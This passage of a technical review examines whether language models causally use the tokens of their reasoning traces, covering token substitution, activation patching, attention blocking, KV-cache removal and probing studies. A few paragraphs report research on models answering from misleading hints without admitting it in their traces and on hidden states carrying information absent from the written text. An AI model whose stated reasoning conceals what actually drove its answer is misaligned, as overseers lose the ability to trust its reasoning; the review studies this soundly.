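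In their search for forks in GPT-3.5's output, described earlier, Bigelow and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each substituted token and looked for abrupt, lasting changes in the distribution of final answers. Each trace took about a million tokens, so they analysed only 30 questions per task. At least one such change occurred in 27% of traces on GSM8K, 63% on a task that asks for the last letters of four names, and none on simple questions about coin flips.

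In one GSM8K trace, most continuations ended in $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after the words "weekly consumption" and in $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Neither answer was correct. The bracket only introduced extra information that the answer didn't require. Deleting the bracket from the finished trace would probably leave the answer as likely as before, even though a different choice at that point usually leads to a different answer.

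The researchers also estimate that on GSM8K a sampled trace has, on average, only an 18% chance of avoiding every large fork. This estimate may be too low because they weighted each of the 30 continuations by its probability. A few continuations could therefore dominate the result, and random variation could then look like a fork.

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 continuations after each token in wrong traces by Llama-3-8B. They called a token critical if none of the continuations after it reached the right answer and almost none did after any later token. They found such a token in all 100 MATH traces and in 99 of 100 GSM8K traces. In one trace the critical token was "owed", and the model got the right answer much more often when it had to write something else there, such as "paid". Across all the traces, banning the critical token raised accuracy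 from zero to about 30%.

On GSM8K, 65% of critical tokens differed from the token that human annotators had marked as the error. Function words or punctuation made up 33 of the 100 critical tokens on GSM8K and 28 on MATH. Some rankings discard these kinds of token early, but greedy pruning has only ranked tokens in traces with right answers, so the two sets of results cover different traces.

Almost any change might help a trace that is bound to fail, so it is useful to compare replacing critical tokens with replacing other tokens. *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which uses a different method to find critical tokens, reports this comparison for 100 wrong traces. Replacing the critical tokens improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random tokens did.

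All of these tests mostly skip tokens like the 4, because the model hardly ever writes anything else there. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) test these tokens too. They take correct GSM8K solutions, replace each token in turn with the model's second and then its third choice, however improbable, and let the model continue with the most probable tokens. They call a token critical if both replacements lead to a wrong answer, and usually fewer than 12% of tokens were critical.

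These tokens seem to be a meaningful group. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.2% on eleven mathematics benchmarks after training only on them, compared with 55.4% after training on the same number of high-entropy tokens and 52.8% after training on all tokens.

The model may still have used the other 88% of tokens. A token falls in that group if even one replacement succeeds, and the replacement may do the same job as the original. In the paper's example, the model writes "determine" instead of "calculate" and still gets the right answer, but it may have used either verb to set up the next step. A replacement also keeps a position at which the model can compute, as in the earlier example of "she" and "Natalia".

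## What do tests on hidden states and attention show?

Replacing "calculate" with "determine" changes the text of a trace but keeps a position at which the model can compute. Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and either change the hidden states at a position, which measures the state effect defined earlier, or block later positions from attending to those states. The result depends on when and at which layer they intervene, and on the substitute states.

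### How the interventions work

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. We could test the first 24 in the clips trace like this:

1. Change the question so that Natalia sold 52 clips in April, and run the model on a trace that starts with 52/2 = 26. Store the hidden state at 26 after layer 8.
2. Run the model on the original question and trace, up to and including the first 24.
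3. During this run, replace the hidden state at 24 after layer 8 with the stored one. The layers above then compute from the replacement.
4. Let the model write the rest. If it takes the number from this position, it should go on to 48 + 26 = 74.

The patch leaves the written token, 24, and its hidden states in lower layers unchanged. A later position reads only those unchanged states from this token in its first eight layers. If it gets the number there, the patch doesn't change that information. A patch in a high layer can therefore have no effect even at a token the model relies on.

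Attention blocking sets the attention score between a later position and the token to minus infinity. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they sum to one. Researchers can block every later position or only the one that produces the answer. If they block only the answer's position, the model may still get the 24 through a position in between, such as "clips", that had already attended to the number.

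Cache removal, which came up earlier, deletes the keys and values stored for a token, usually while the model is still writing.

| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Hidden states at chosen positions, from one layer upwards | The text, and whatever later positions read from lower layers |
| Attention blocking | What the blocked positions can read directly | Copies of the information at other positions |
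| Cache removal | What positions after the removal can read directly | Copies made before the removal |
| Deleting the token and rerunning the model | The text and every later hidden state | Other text that states or implies the same thing |

### Information the model has already read

Information copied from earlier tokens into the keys and values of later ones can matter a great deal. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. A program then removes the block from the KV cache, so the model continues from the summaries alone. But the model computed each summary's keys and values while it could still read the block, so they can still carry information from it.

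To see whether this mattered, the researchers kept the summaries' words but recomputed their keys and values without the blocks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model had trained with the original cache entries and the recomputed ones were unfamiliar. Still, the summaries' hidden states apparently held useful information missing from their words.

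They also inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a small network to predict the digits from the keys and values at later summaries. The network got 60% to 70% of the digits right from the summary of that block, compared with 10% for guessing, although the summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode. It got 27% right for Qwen3-8B and 23% for Qwen3-32B from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone.

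Recomputing a cache can also shift later tokens to new positions. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, separated the two effects. They used facts in a prompt instead of a reasoning trace. In one example, the prompt says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. A later update names a different creator. The researchers asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records, and blocked attention to the record that named Mignola.

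| Model | Everything readable | Old record blocked | Old record blocked and later states rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

The table gives accuracy on 600 such questions. Rebuilding means recomputing the later hidden states at the same positions, without access to the old record. Moving the existing states to new positions changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Blocking attention to the record lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 14 points. Also removing the record's influence on later states brought the total drop to 56 points, so blocking attention alone missed three quarters of the effect.

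### Patching a step with a predicted result

When a patch changes a model's answer, it may simply have disrupted the calculation. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) addressed this problem in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by working out in advance which answer each patch should produce.

They gave Qwen3 models lists of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y", where X and Y are made-up names such as Grunkum. Each question asks the model to follow a chain of two to six links, or hops, and to write down the name it reaches at each step. The model can't know the names from training. For each step, the researchers did the following:

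1. They changed one fact in the prompt so that the step led to a different name, and had the model write its reasoning for this altered version.
2. They stored the hidden states at the tokens of the new name.
3. They went back to the original prompt and reasoning, and put the stored states at the tokens of the old name, in one layer.
4. They had the model write the rest, always picking the most probable token, and checked whether it gave the answer that follows from the new name.

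The original prompt contained all the facts needed to continue from the new name. The test included only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly and in the right format, which left 224 of 250 questions for Qwen3-4B.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Model gives the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Changing the name in the written text | 88.2% |
| Patching the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
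| Patching the name in the step, layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patching the name in the step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patching random positions, layer 8 | 11.3% |
| Patching after the model has answered | 0% |

Patching the prompt gives a rough ceiling on how often this technique can succeed, because the model then writes all of its reasoning from the altered fact. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report that patching a step reaches about 96% of that ceiling, but 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%. Either way, the model was clearly using what it had stored at most of these names. Patching a step led to some other wrong answer in at most 19% of cases. As a further check, the researchers patched in names that weren't in the prompt, and the model gave those names as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases.

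The effect of patching disappeared by layer 20 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, probably because attention in lower layers had already copied the name to later positions. A researcher who patched only layer 25 would have found no effect and might have concluded that the model did not use its reasoning steps.

Changing the written name switched the model's answer more often than patching it did. On the same items, 111 answers switched only with the text edit and 14 only with the patch, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The difference was 20.2 points on two-hop questions and 6.6 on six-hop questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model's computation depends on its steps, especially on easy questions, and that results from text edits should be treated as upper limits.

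The patch may also understate the name's effect, because some information about the original name could survive it. With a patch at layer 8, later positions could still read the original name from the layers below, whereas a text edit changes the name in every layer. The researchers also had to cut the patch short when the two names had different numbers of tokens. Part of the difference between the patch and the text edit may therefore come from this surviving information.

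The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less. Patching produced the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68% at two hops to 30% at six. For Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% throughout. Text edits produced the predicted answer in 67.6% of cases for the smaller model. Qwen3-1.7B had only 120 usable runs, so its figures for each number of hops are rough.

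Nobody ranked the tokens in these traces, but the names are a good test case for ranking by surprisal. Once the model has found the right fact, it probably gives the name a probability close to 1, so the name would have low surprisal and look expendable. Yet replacing the name's hidden states usually changed the answer in a predictable way.

The researchers patched only the names, in a task where each step needs the name before it, so the test isn't evidence about words like "she". Predicting what answer a patch should produce is also much harder for a pronoun.

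### An index that gives the same model zero

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) report a very different result for Qwen3-4B. They run a model on one prompt with reasoning and one without, and copy hidden states from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning text. Then they measure how far the log probability of a given answer falls. For comparison, they do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning.

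Call the two falls at layer $\ell$ $\Delta_{\text{trace},\ell}$ and $\Delta_{\text{control},\ell}$, and count any rise as zero. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) is

$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace},\ell} - \Delta_{\text{control},\ell})}{\max(\Delta_{\text{trace},\ell} + \Delta_{\text{control},\ell},\ 0.001)}$$

The index is zero if the two falls add up to less than 0.0001. Otherwise it ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 when patching the reasoning does no more harm than patching elsewhere, and 1 when only patching the reasoning does harm.

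Because the index is a ratio, it doesn't measure the size of an effect. Falls of 0.9 and 0.3 give an index of 0.5, as do falls of 0.009 and 0.003. If both falls are 2, the index is zero, even though patching the reasoning cut the answer's probability to about a seventh of its original value.

For Qwen3-4B, the average index was 0.0000 on StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low value at a late layer doesn't show that the model bypassed its reasoning. The model may have read the text in earlier layers and moved the information to other positions. That fits the lookup experiment, where late patches had no effect. But it can't fully explain the result here, because the index was also zero in Qwen3-4B's early layers.

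The two studies also used very different tasks. Qwen3-4B may be able to answer many StrategyQA questions from memory, and it didn't write the reasoning it was given. The prompt included facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset before "Let's think step by step", so the test measures whether the model needs supporting text written by someone else. It covered only the first 20 questions.

The two experiments also took their patches from different sources. In the lookup experiment, each patch held a specific alternative name, which the model could use to reach a different answer. Here, the patches came from the same token positions in a shorter prompt that went straight from the question to the answer. They might hold words such as "Final answer", and many of the positions lie beyond the end of the shorter prompt, so it is unclear what the model received there. Such a patch can remove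 information from the reasoning but doesn't indicate any particular new answer.

Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted how often the model wrote the predicted answer. The CMI compares how much an existing answer's probability falls when the reasoning is patched with how much it falls when random positions are patched. Some of those random positions may be in the question, where a patch could lower the probability just as much. Both results could therefore be correct, and neither shows how much Qwen3-4B uses its reasoning in general.

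The paper's summary table also seems to contain an error. Its rows for Microsoft's phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, with a mean index of 0.0107, 32 layers, effects only in layers 29 to 31, and 2.66% of layers active. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row was probably copied from the other. This makes the paper's comparisons between small models hard to trust.

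The index varied greatly between problems on GSM8K. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues scored 20 problems with DialoGPT-large, an old model for casual conversation, again using reasoning from the dataset. Five problems scored zero, the clips problem scored 0.47, and the highest score was 0.87. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on the reasoning when a problem needs more calculation.

### The same model on other tasks

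How much a model depends on its reasoning seems to vary with whether it has another way to get the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text edits that each had one correct result, like the patches in the lookup experiment. In one task, the model fills in a checklist for a student's chemistry answer and adds up the points. Changing an entry from true to false should lower the score by a known amount. In another task, the model tracks the values of variables in a short program and then gives the output, and the researchers changed one of those values.

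Here are the results for Qwen3-4B alongside those from the other two studies:

| Task | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following invented facts | A name, in the text | Predicted answer in 88% of cases |
| Following invented facts | A name, in hidden states at layer 8 | Predicted answer in 77% |
| Grading chemistry answers | The checklist | Matching score in 74% |
| Predicting a program's output | The list of variable values | Matching output in 22% |
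| StrategyQA | Hidden states at the supplied reasoning | Index of 0.0000 |

In the programming task, the model can ignore the edited values and work out the output from the code. The much larger Qwen3-235B did this even more often. Its output matched its own list of values 74% of the time before the edit, but the edited list only 17% of the time. This is arguably sensible, since the edited list contradicts the program.

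A model may also try to follow an edit but get the calculation wrong, so Somov and colleagues had models pass the checklist or list of values to a tool that did the calculation. In most cases, this nearly eliminated the drop in consistency after an edit. But a model only has to copy the edited text to use the tool, so the result shows that the model could read the edit without showing that it would have used it when answering by itself.

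### Hidden states that are enough for an answer

Researchers can also test sufficiency by copying a hidden state into a run that has no reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solve GSM8K problems with a reasoning trace. They then prompted each model for the answer alone, copied the hidden state of one trace token into the last position of this second prompt, and let the model continue.

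Without a trace, Llama-3.1-8B answered 8.7% of the problems correctly. With the right patch, it could answer 99.5%, including nearly all of those it had got wrong with a trace. But this counts a problem as solved if any patch works, and the researchers tried every token at about half of the layers. A 150-token trace gives roughly 2,400 attempts. The success rate for individual patches is more informative:

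| Kind of token | Example | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | eats | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Names, objects and pronouns | Janet, she | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Other words | the, for | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Results of calculations | 13 in 16 − 3 = 13 | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Punctuation | full stop | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Numbers going into a calculation | 16 and 3 | 13.2% | 11.5% |

This is almost the reverse of greedy pruning, which keeps equations longest and removes pronouns early. The contrast could suggest, perhaps wrongly, that pruning discards the tokens with the most useful hidden states.

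The text that the models wrote after the patch suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the hidden state at a verb may help mainly because it makes the model start a sentence of working, rather than because it contains the solution. Patches from verbs made Llama-3.1-8B write out full reasoning in 30% of cases, despite an instruction not to, and over 60% of those attempts were correct. Patches from numbers usually made it give a short, immediate answer, and across all patches such answers were right only 11% of the time.

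Patches from the first quarter of the trace also worked more often than those from the last quarter (34% versus 22% for Llama-3.1-8B). That makes sense if the patches restart the reasoning, since the model had usually not reached the answer so early. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, patches from the last quarter worked best. About a fifth of the successful patches still worked after the researchers replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size, so in those cases disturbing the prompt seems to have been enough.

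A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), reports that a simple classifier can predict from a hidden state alone whether patching it into a different run will help. But a state that helps there may not have mattered in the run it came from. When the model originally answered, it could also read the rest of its trace, so it may not have used "she" at all.

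In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what a model represents and what affects its answer. They split the hidden state at the answer's position into separate features, with and without a reasoning trace, and compared the two sets. Then, in the run without a trace, they removed the features that appeared in both. In cases with above-average overlap, the removal had an above-average effect on the answer's probability only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

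### Removing reasoning tokens from the cache

Long traces can fill a chip's memory, so many programs limit the KV cache and discard some entries as the model writes. They usually keep the entries for tokens that score highest on some measure of importance. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu et al., 2026) found that keeping entries at random works about as well, as long as the question is always kept.

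Each attention head has its own share of the cache, and the researchers' method discards different tokens from each share. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B got 93.9% right with the full cache and 87.4% with about a quarter of it, chosen at random. Accuracy with the scoring methods ranged from 70.3% to 86.4%. When the random method could also discard parts of the question, accuracy fell to 45.9%.

The three quarters of the reasoning tokens that were discarded may still have contributed to the computation. The program never discards the most recent tokens, so the model can read each one for a while and copy information from it. *LazyEviction* (2025) reports that over 90% of tokens regain importance, as measured by attention, after losing it. For 80% of the tokens in a Qwen model's traces on MATH-500, the longest gap before a token regained importance was under 175 tokens. These short gaps suggest that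 the model does much of its reading of a token soon after writing it, although high attention doesn't prove that the model uses the token.

Models also restate what they still need. Wang, Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when every head lost the same tokens, so the restatements apparently made up for most of the missing entries. For information that the text doesn't repeat, copies in several heads matter more. The researchers planted a fact such as "Let zq = 4729" in a trace, kept it in only some of Qwen3-4B's eight groups of heads, and later asked for the value:

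| Groups of heads that kept the fact | Correct value given |
|---|---|
| The best one alone | 3% |
| The second best alone | 1% |
| Both together | 60% |
| Three | 83% |
| All eight | 99% |

Restoring one copy at a time would show that almost no copy is enough on its own, and removing one at a time would probably show that none is necessary. The copies have to be tested together, like the two 24s in the clips trace.

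Random removal fails when the answer depends on something the text states only once. In a test where a passcode appeared long before the question, the model never recovered it under random removal, but recovered it 84% of the time under R-KV, a scoring method that favours tokens unlike the rest. Wang, Qiu and colleagues say this situation is rare in real reasoning.

*Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026) reports much worse results. With an attention-based scoring method, accuracy was 30% when the cache held 1,024 tokens and 2% when it held 256 or fewer. The paper compares discarding a reasoning token to deleting a variable from a running program. Some of the lost accuracy may come from discarding the question. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues made another attention-based method always keep the question, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 70.3% to 82.9%.

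*SkipKV* (2025) found that traces became longer after R-KV removed entries from the cache, and suggests that the models may be regenerating lost steps. If so, the answer could stay the same even though the model needed the missing text, as can happen with resampling. *Think Clearly* (2025) argues that removing redundant tokens from the cache can improve reasoning. If that is right, those tokens were making answers worse rather than having no effect.

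### When a larger likelihood shift means less faithful reasoning

Jia and colleagues, whose three requirements for a faithful trace came up earlier, measure necessity by blocking attention. They compute the distribution over answers normally and then again with the answer's positions blocked from reading the trace. They do the same with the question blocked, to find out whether the model takes a shortcut from the question to the answer:

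$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(A \mid Q, R)\,\|\,P(A \mid Q)\big)$$

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(A \mid Q, R)\,\|\,P(A \mid R)\big)$$

A high KL-Nec should mean that the answer depends on the trace, and a high KL-DE should mean that it depends directly on the question. But blocking the question leaves copies of its contents in the trace's hidden states. Blocking the trace doesn't have this problem, because the question comes first, so its hidden states contain nothing from the trace.

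Their other measures use gradients. Let $g_t$ be how strongly the answer's log probability responds to a tiny change in the vector that represents token $t$ at the model's input. The share of this sensitivity that falls on the trace is

$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in R} g_t}{\sum_{t \in Q,R,A} g_t}$$

Grad-DE is the corresponding share for the question. Neither measure removes anything, so they avoid unusual inputs, but they describe only very small changes.

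To check the measures, the researchers added misleading hints to GPQA science questions and selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether each trace contained an admission of using the hint. Such admissions appeared in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so the researchers took Qwen3-8B to be more faithful. The gradient measures gave the same ranking. KL-Nec showed a clear difference in the wrong direction, with blocking the trace shifting the DeepSeek model's answers more.

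The shift may have been small because the hint was still in the question. Qwen3-8B may have used its trace when it answered, but with the trace blocked, it could take the same answer directly from the hint.

The KL divergence also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking the trace lowers the probability of one from 75% to 25%, the divergence is 0.55. A fall from 50.1% to 0.1%, which is also 50 points, gives a divergence of 2.77. In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE rose and fell with the uncertainty of the answer, so it wasn't measuring only the shortcut. Grad-DE changed much more smoothly.

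However, the comparison only weakly supports the gradient measures. With only two models, any measure has an even chance of ordering them correctly. Also, a model that admits to a hint does not necessarily depend on the trace, because it could mention the professor's guess and still copy it from the question.

Likelihoods can also be a poor guide to the answers a model writes. In another test, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues gave eight models a duration of 12 hours, then told them to change it to 18 and keep the same unit. Blocking the old record made all eight favour 18 over 12 more strongly, but six of them gave fewer complete answers because they left out the unit, got it wrong or failed to stop writing.

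KL-Nec is closely related to the likelihood that greedy pruning uses. The divergence is the average fall in log probability over the answers the model might give:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_a P(a)\,\big[\log P(a) - \log P'(a)\big]$$

When the model is almost certain of its answer, this is nearly the same as the fall in ANS, except that the whole trace is missing instead of one token. Greedy pruning compares tokens within a single trace, so differences in confidence between models matter less. But even in greedy pruning, a token the model uses can appear unused if the question supplies the same information.

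## Does a model's internal record of importance show what it uses?

A ranking made by deleting tokens could be an artefact of the deletions. One reply is that the model's attention or hidden states can be used to predict which tokens or steps will rank as important. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, makes this argument about importance scores from resampling. It reports that small classifiers trained on hidden states can identify the important sentences, and takes this as a sign that the scores reflect "genuine properties of the model's computation". Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that attention predicts their pruning results, and they similarly conclude that models encode how important each token is.

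If a ranking can be predicted on new traces, it must follow some pattern, because nobody could predict a random one. But that pattern may have little to do with what the model used. Greedy pruning removes pronouns early and keeps digits, and a model's hidden states are bound to differ between the two. A classifier could therefore predict the ranking fairly well just by distinguishing digits from pronouns.

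### Predicting pruning from attention

Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small neural network to predict the likelihood that remains after deleting a given token. Its input was the average attention the token received from all later positions, with one number per attention head in Llama-3.1-8B. After training on 200 GSM8K examples, its predictions for 1,000 other examples correlated with the true values at 0.88.

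How impressive this is depends on whether they calculated the correlation within each trace or across the tokens of all traces together, which they don't say. Under JOINT, the likelihood after deleting token $i$ is the likelihood of the complete trace plus the change that the deletion makes:

$$L_i = \text{JOINT}(R) + \Delta_i$$

The first term is the same for every token in a trace but differs a lot between traces, partly because longer traces are less likely. Suppose it is −40 for one trace and −90 for another, and each contains a "she" and a 24 with the earlier changes of +1.9 and −4.9. If a network predicted −40 for both tokens in the first trace and −90 for both in the second, its correlation across the four tokens would be 0.99, though its predictions wouldn't distinguish "she" from 24. Attention weights could easily reveal a trace's length, because they sum to one at each position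 and are spread over more tokens in a longer trace.

There are some signs that the correlation was computed within each trace, which would make it more meaningful. The network follows a method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) that computes a separate correlation for each example. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also say that their training objective emphasises relative importance rather than absolute scale. But even within a trace, a few tokens whose deletion does great damage could account for much of the correlation. The network might still be bad at ordering the tokens whose deletion does little damage, which are the ones a ranking marks as expendable. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also report no comparison with a network that is given only each token's type.

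Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that attention alone is an unreliable guide to influence. Their method uses deletions to learn how much weight to give each attention head. To train it, they deleted a random half of the tokens by blocking attention to them, measured how much less likely the model's response became, and repeated this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. On traces from a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the trained method predicted the effect of new deletions about as well as methods that run many deletions on every trace, and better than a plain average over heads.

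Such a predictor learns the effects of the deletions it is trained on. In the clips trace, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' random deletions would sometimes remove both 24s and so measure their joint effect. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained their network on deletions of one token at a time, so it would learn that removing the first 24 has little effect as long as the second remains.

### Finding the steps that can go

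Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for signs of importance in hidden states. They studied sentences instead of tokens, using reasoning traces from five open models on MATH-500 and HARP, a larger set of competition problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with a trace and usually failed without one.

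To deal with the copying loophole, they also deleted every sentence that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, then dropped any trace that no longer led to the right answer. On HARP, between 33% and 68% of the correct traces remained. Finally, they cut each trace at the first point where it was enough to produce the answer, which left between a third and two thirds of it on average.

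From this shortened trace they removed sentences one at a time, as long as the rest, $T$, passed two tests. The first is sufficiency: when made to answer at once, the model must be right in at least four of five samples. The second, attainability, compares perplexities:

$$\text{Attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(T) - \text{PPL}(\text{complete trace})}{\text{PPL}(\text{answer alone}) - \text{PPL}(\text{complete trace})}$$

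This value equals 1 if the remaining text is as predictable as the complete trace, and 0 if it is as surprising as stating the answer straight after the question. The threshold is 0.8. Without this test, a trace containing only the right answer would pass. But with the test, a sentence can count as important because the text reads oddly without it.

The researchers call what remains the core. They tried three orders for removing sentences. One used gradients, which measure how strongly each sentence affects the probabilities of later ones. Another used importance judgements by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third was random. The table gives the average size of the core as a share of the shortened trace:

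| Model | HARP, gradients | HARP, random | MATH-500, gradients | MATH-500, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0% | 26.2% | 30.8% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 26.4% | 29.7% | 22.1% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 27.0% | 29.2% | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 28.1% | 32.1% | 27.8% | 30.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 26.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

Gradients beat random order in nine of the ten cases, but only by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. Random order did better for OLMo-3 on HARP, although the paper elsewhere gives 20.1% for the gradient core in that case, which would reverse the result. Gemini's order left the largest core every time, between 31% and 43%.

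Random order probably does so well because the procedure keeps removing sentences until it can't remove any single one that remains. The order mostly affects which of many possible cores is left. A sentence outside the core may have been just as useful to the model as one inside it, as with repeated numbers under greedy pruning.

Nikankin and colleagues also changed one sentence at a time, leaving the rest of the text intact. They deleted the sentence, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its hidden states with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the change did not meaningfully affect whether the model could still answer. They attribute this to redundancy in the traces. So most sentences in a core become necessary only after many others have been removed.

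### What the probes pick up

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden states. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to distinguish core sentences from those that the gradient method had discarded first. With equal numbers of each, the probes were right 80% to 84% of the time. Gemini, reading the text, was right at most 60% of the time.

This result could be circular, because the gradients came from the same model as the hidden states. The researchers therefore trained new probes on labels from the random removal order, and accuracy was still 75% to 83%. With random labels, it fell to chance. This control shows that the probes respond to whether the procedure can remove a sentence, and not just to the gradients.

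Several other choices make the task easier than it sounds. The researchers left out the borderline sentences, the 40% to 53% that were neither in the core nor among the first removed. They report each probe's best test accuracy during training, which slightly overstates how well it did. They also seem to have split the data by sentence rather than by problem, so a probe could have seen other sentences from the same trace in training. Probes on a network with random weights, which can't do any mathematics, still did better than chance.

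The comparison with Gemini is also uneven, because the probes learned from labelled examples and Gemini had none. Gemini's instructions defined a removable sentence as one that later sentences don't logically depend on, which isn't quite what the procedure tests either. ModernBERT, a text model that the researchers trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison. It did better with the preceding text than without it, but still worse than the probes.

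One result suggests that the probes don't detect a record of what the model used. Nikankin and colleagues fed each model's traces to the other models and trained probes on the hidden states of the models reading them. These probes predicted which sentences were removable for the original model about as well as probes trained on its own hidden states. The researchers conclude that importance is a fairly universal concept. But a model reading a trace can't contain a record of how another model used it. Both models process the same text, so the probes are probably detecting something about the question and the trace that a capable model can infer.

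The timing also supports this conclusion. When the model has just written "So she sold 24 clips in May", it hasn't yet done the final addition. Its hidden states can contain at most a prediction that the sentence will be needed, and that prediction would be the same whether the model later took the 24 from this sentence or from the one before.

### Can a reader find the steps that change the outcome?

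Du and colleagues tried to predict a different kind of importance, a step's advantage, which they estimated by resampling. They first asked language models of up to 32 billion parameters to rate the steps in responses by Qwen3-1.7B. The models did this badly, although larger ones did better. Du and colleagues then trained models, called critics, to predict how likely the response was to reach its original answer from each step, and calculated the advantages from those predictions.

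The stronger critics identified consequential steps much better in wrong responses than in right ones. In wrong responses, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the best achievable figure of about 61% given the sampling noise in the estimates. In right responses, 8% to 16% were, compared with a best achievable 72%. Picking steps at random would give about 2%. Part of the critics' success on wrong responses may come from an easy clue, since the step that states a wrong final answer is often consequential.

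Du and colleagues conclude that the text contains little usable information about which steps matter in a correct solution. That is the relevant case here, because greedy pruning has ranked tokens only in traces with correct answers. But the critics also had hidden states to draw on. Each was a language model with an extra output layer on top of its hidden states, and one started as Qwen3-1.7B, the model that had written the responses. That critic did about as well as one with 27 billion parameters. So advantage was hard to recover even from the hidden states of a model trained for the purpose.

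This is compatible with the high accuracy of the probes because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of important steps and 80% of unimportant ones. If only 2% of steps are important, the probe correctly flags 1.6% of all steps and wrongly flags 19.6%, so about 8% of the steps it flags are important. The probes and the critics also had different targets. A sentence can be easy to remove from a finished trace and still have changed the model's approach, as when the model decided to convert 66666 to decimal.

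### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can recover information that plays no part in the answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. Probes on the hidden states at the end of traces that never mention the hint identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time. The paper rightly treats whether the hint drove the answer as a separate question, because a model could represent a hint without using it.

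A probe's practical value also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses probes to detect when a model has settled on its answer, and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. But a program outside the model reads the signal and acts on it, so the model itself might not use it.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) avoids this problem by defining importance through an intervention. A step matters if the computation behind it, as distinct from its wording, helps produce the model's prediction of the answer. The method estimates this from how much the intervention changes the model's confidence in the answer.

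For probes, the equivalent would be to change the signal itself. A linear probe scores a hidden state $h$ by how far it points along a direction $w$, so one can set that score to a chosen value $c$ and leave everything at right angles to $w$ alone:

$$h' = h + \frac{c - w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Nikankin and colleagues report no experiment of this kind. Their main probes are nonlinear and combine all layers, so they have no single direction to change. But they also trained linear probes, which have one direction per layer and were right 75% to 86% of the time. One could use such a direction to lower the probe's score at a core sentence, let the model continue, and see whether it relies on the sentence less. Changes of equal size in random directions would show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone. If changing the probe's direction had no more effect than the random changes,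 the model probably wasn't using the signal at that point.

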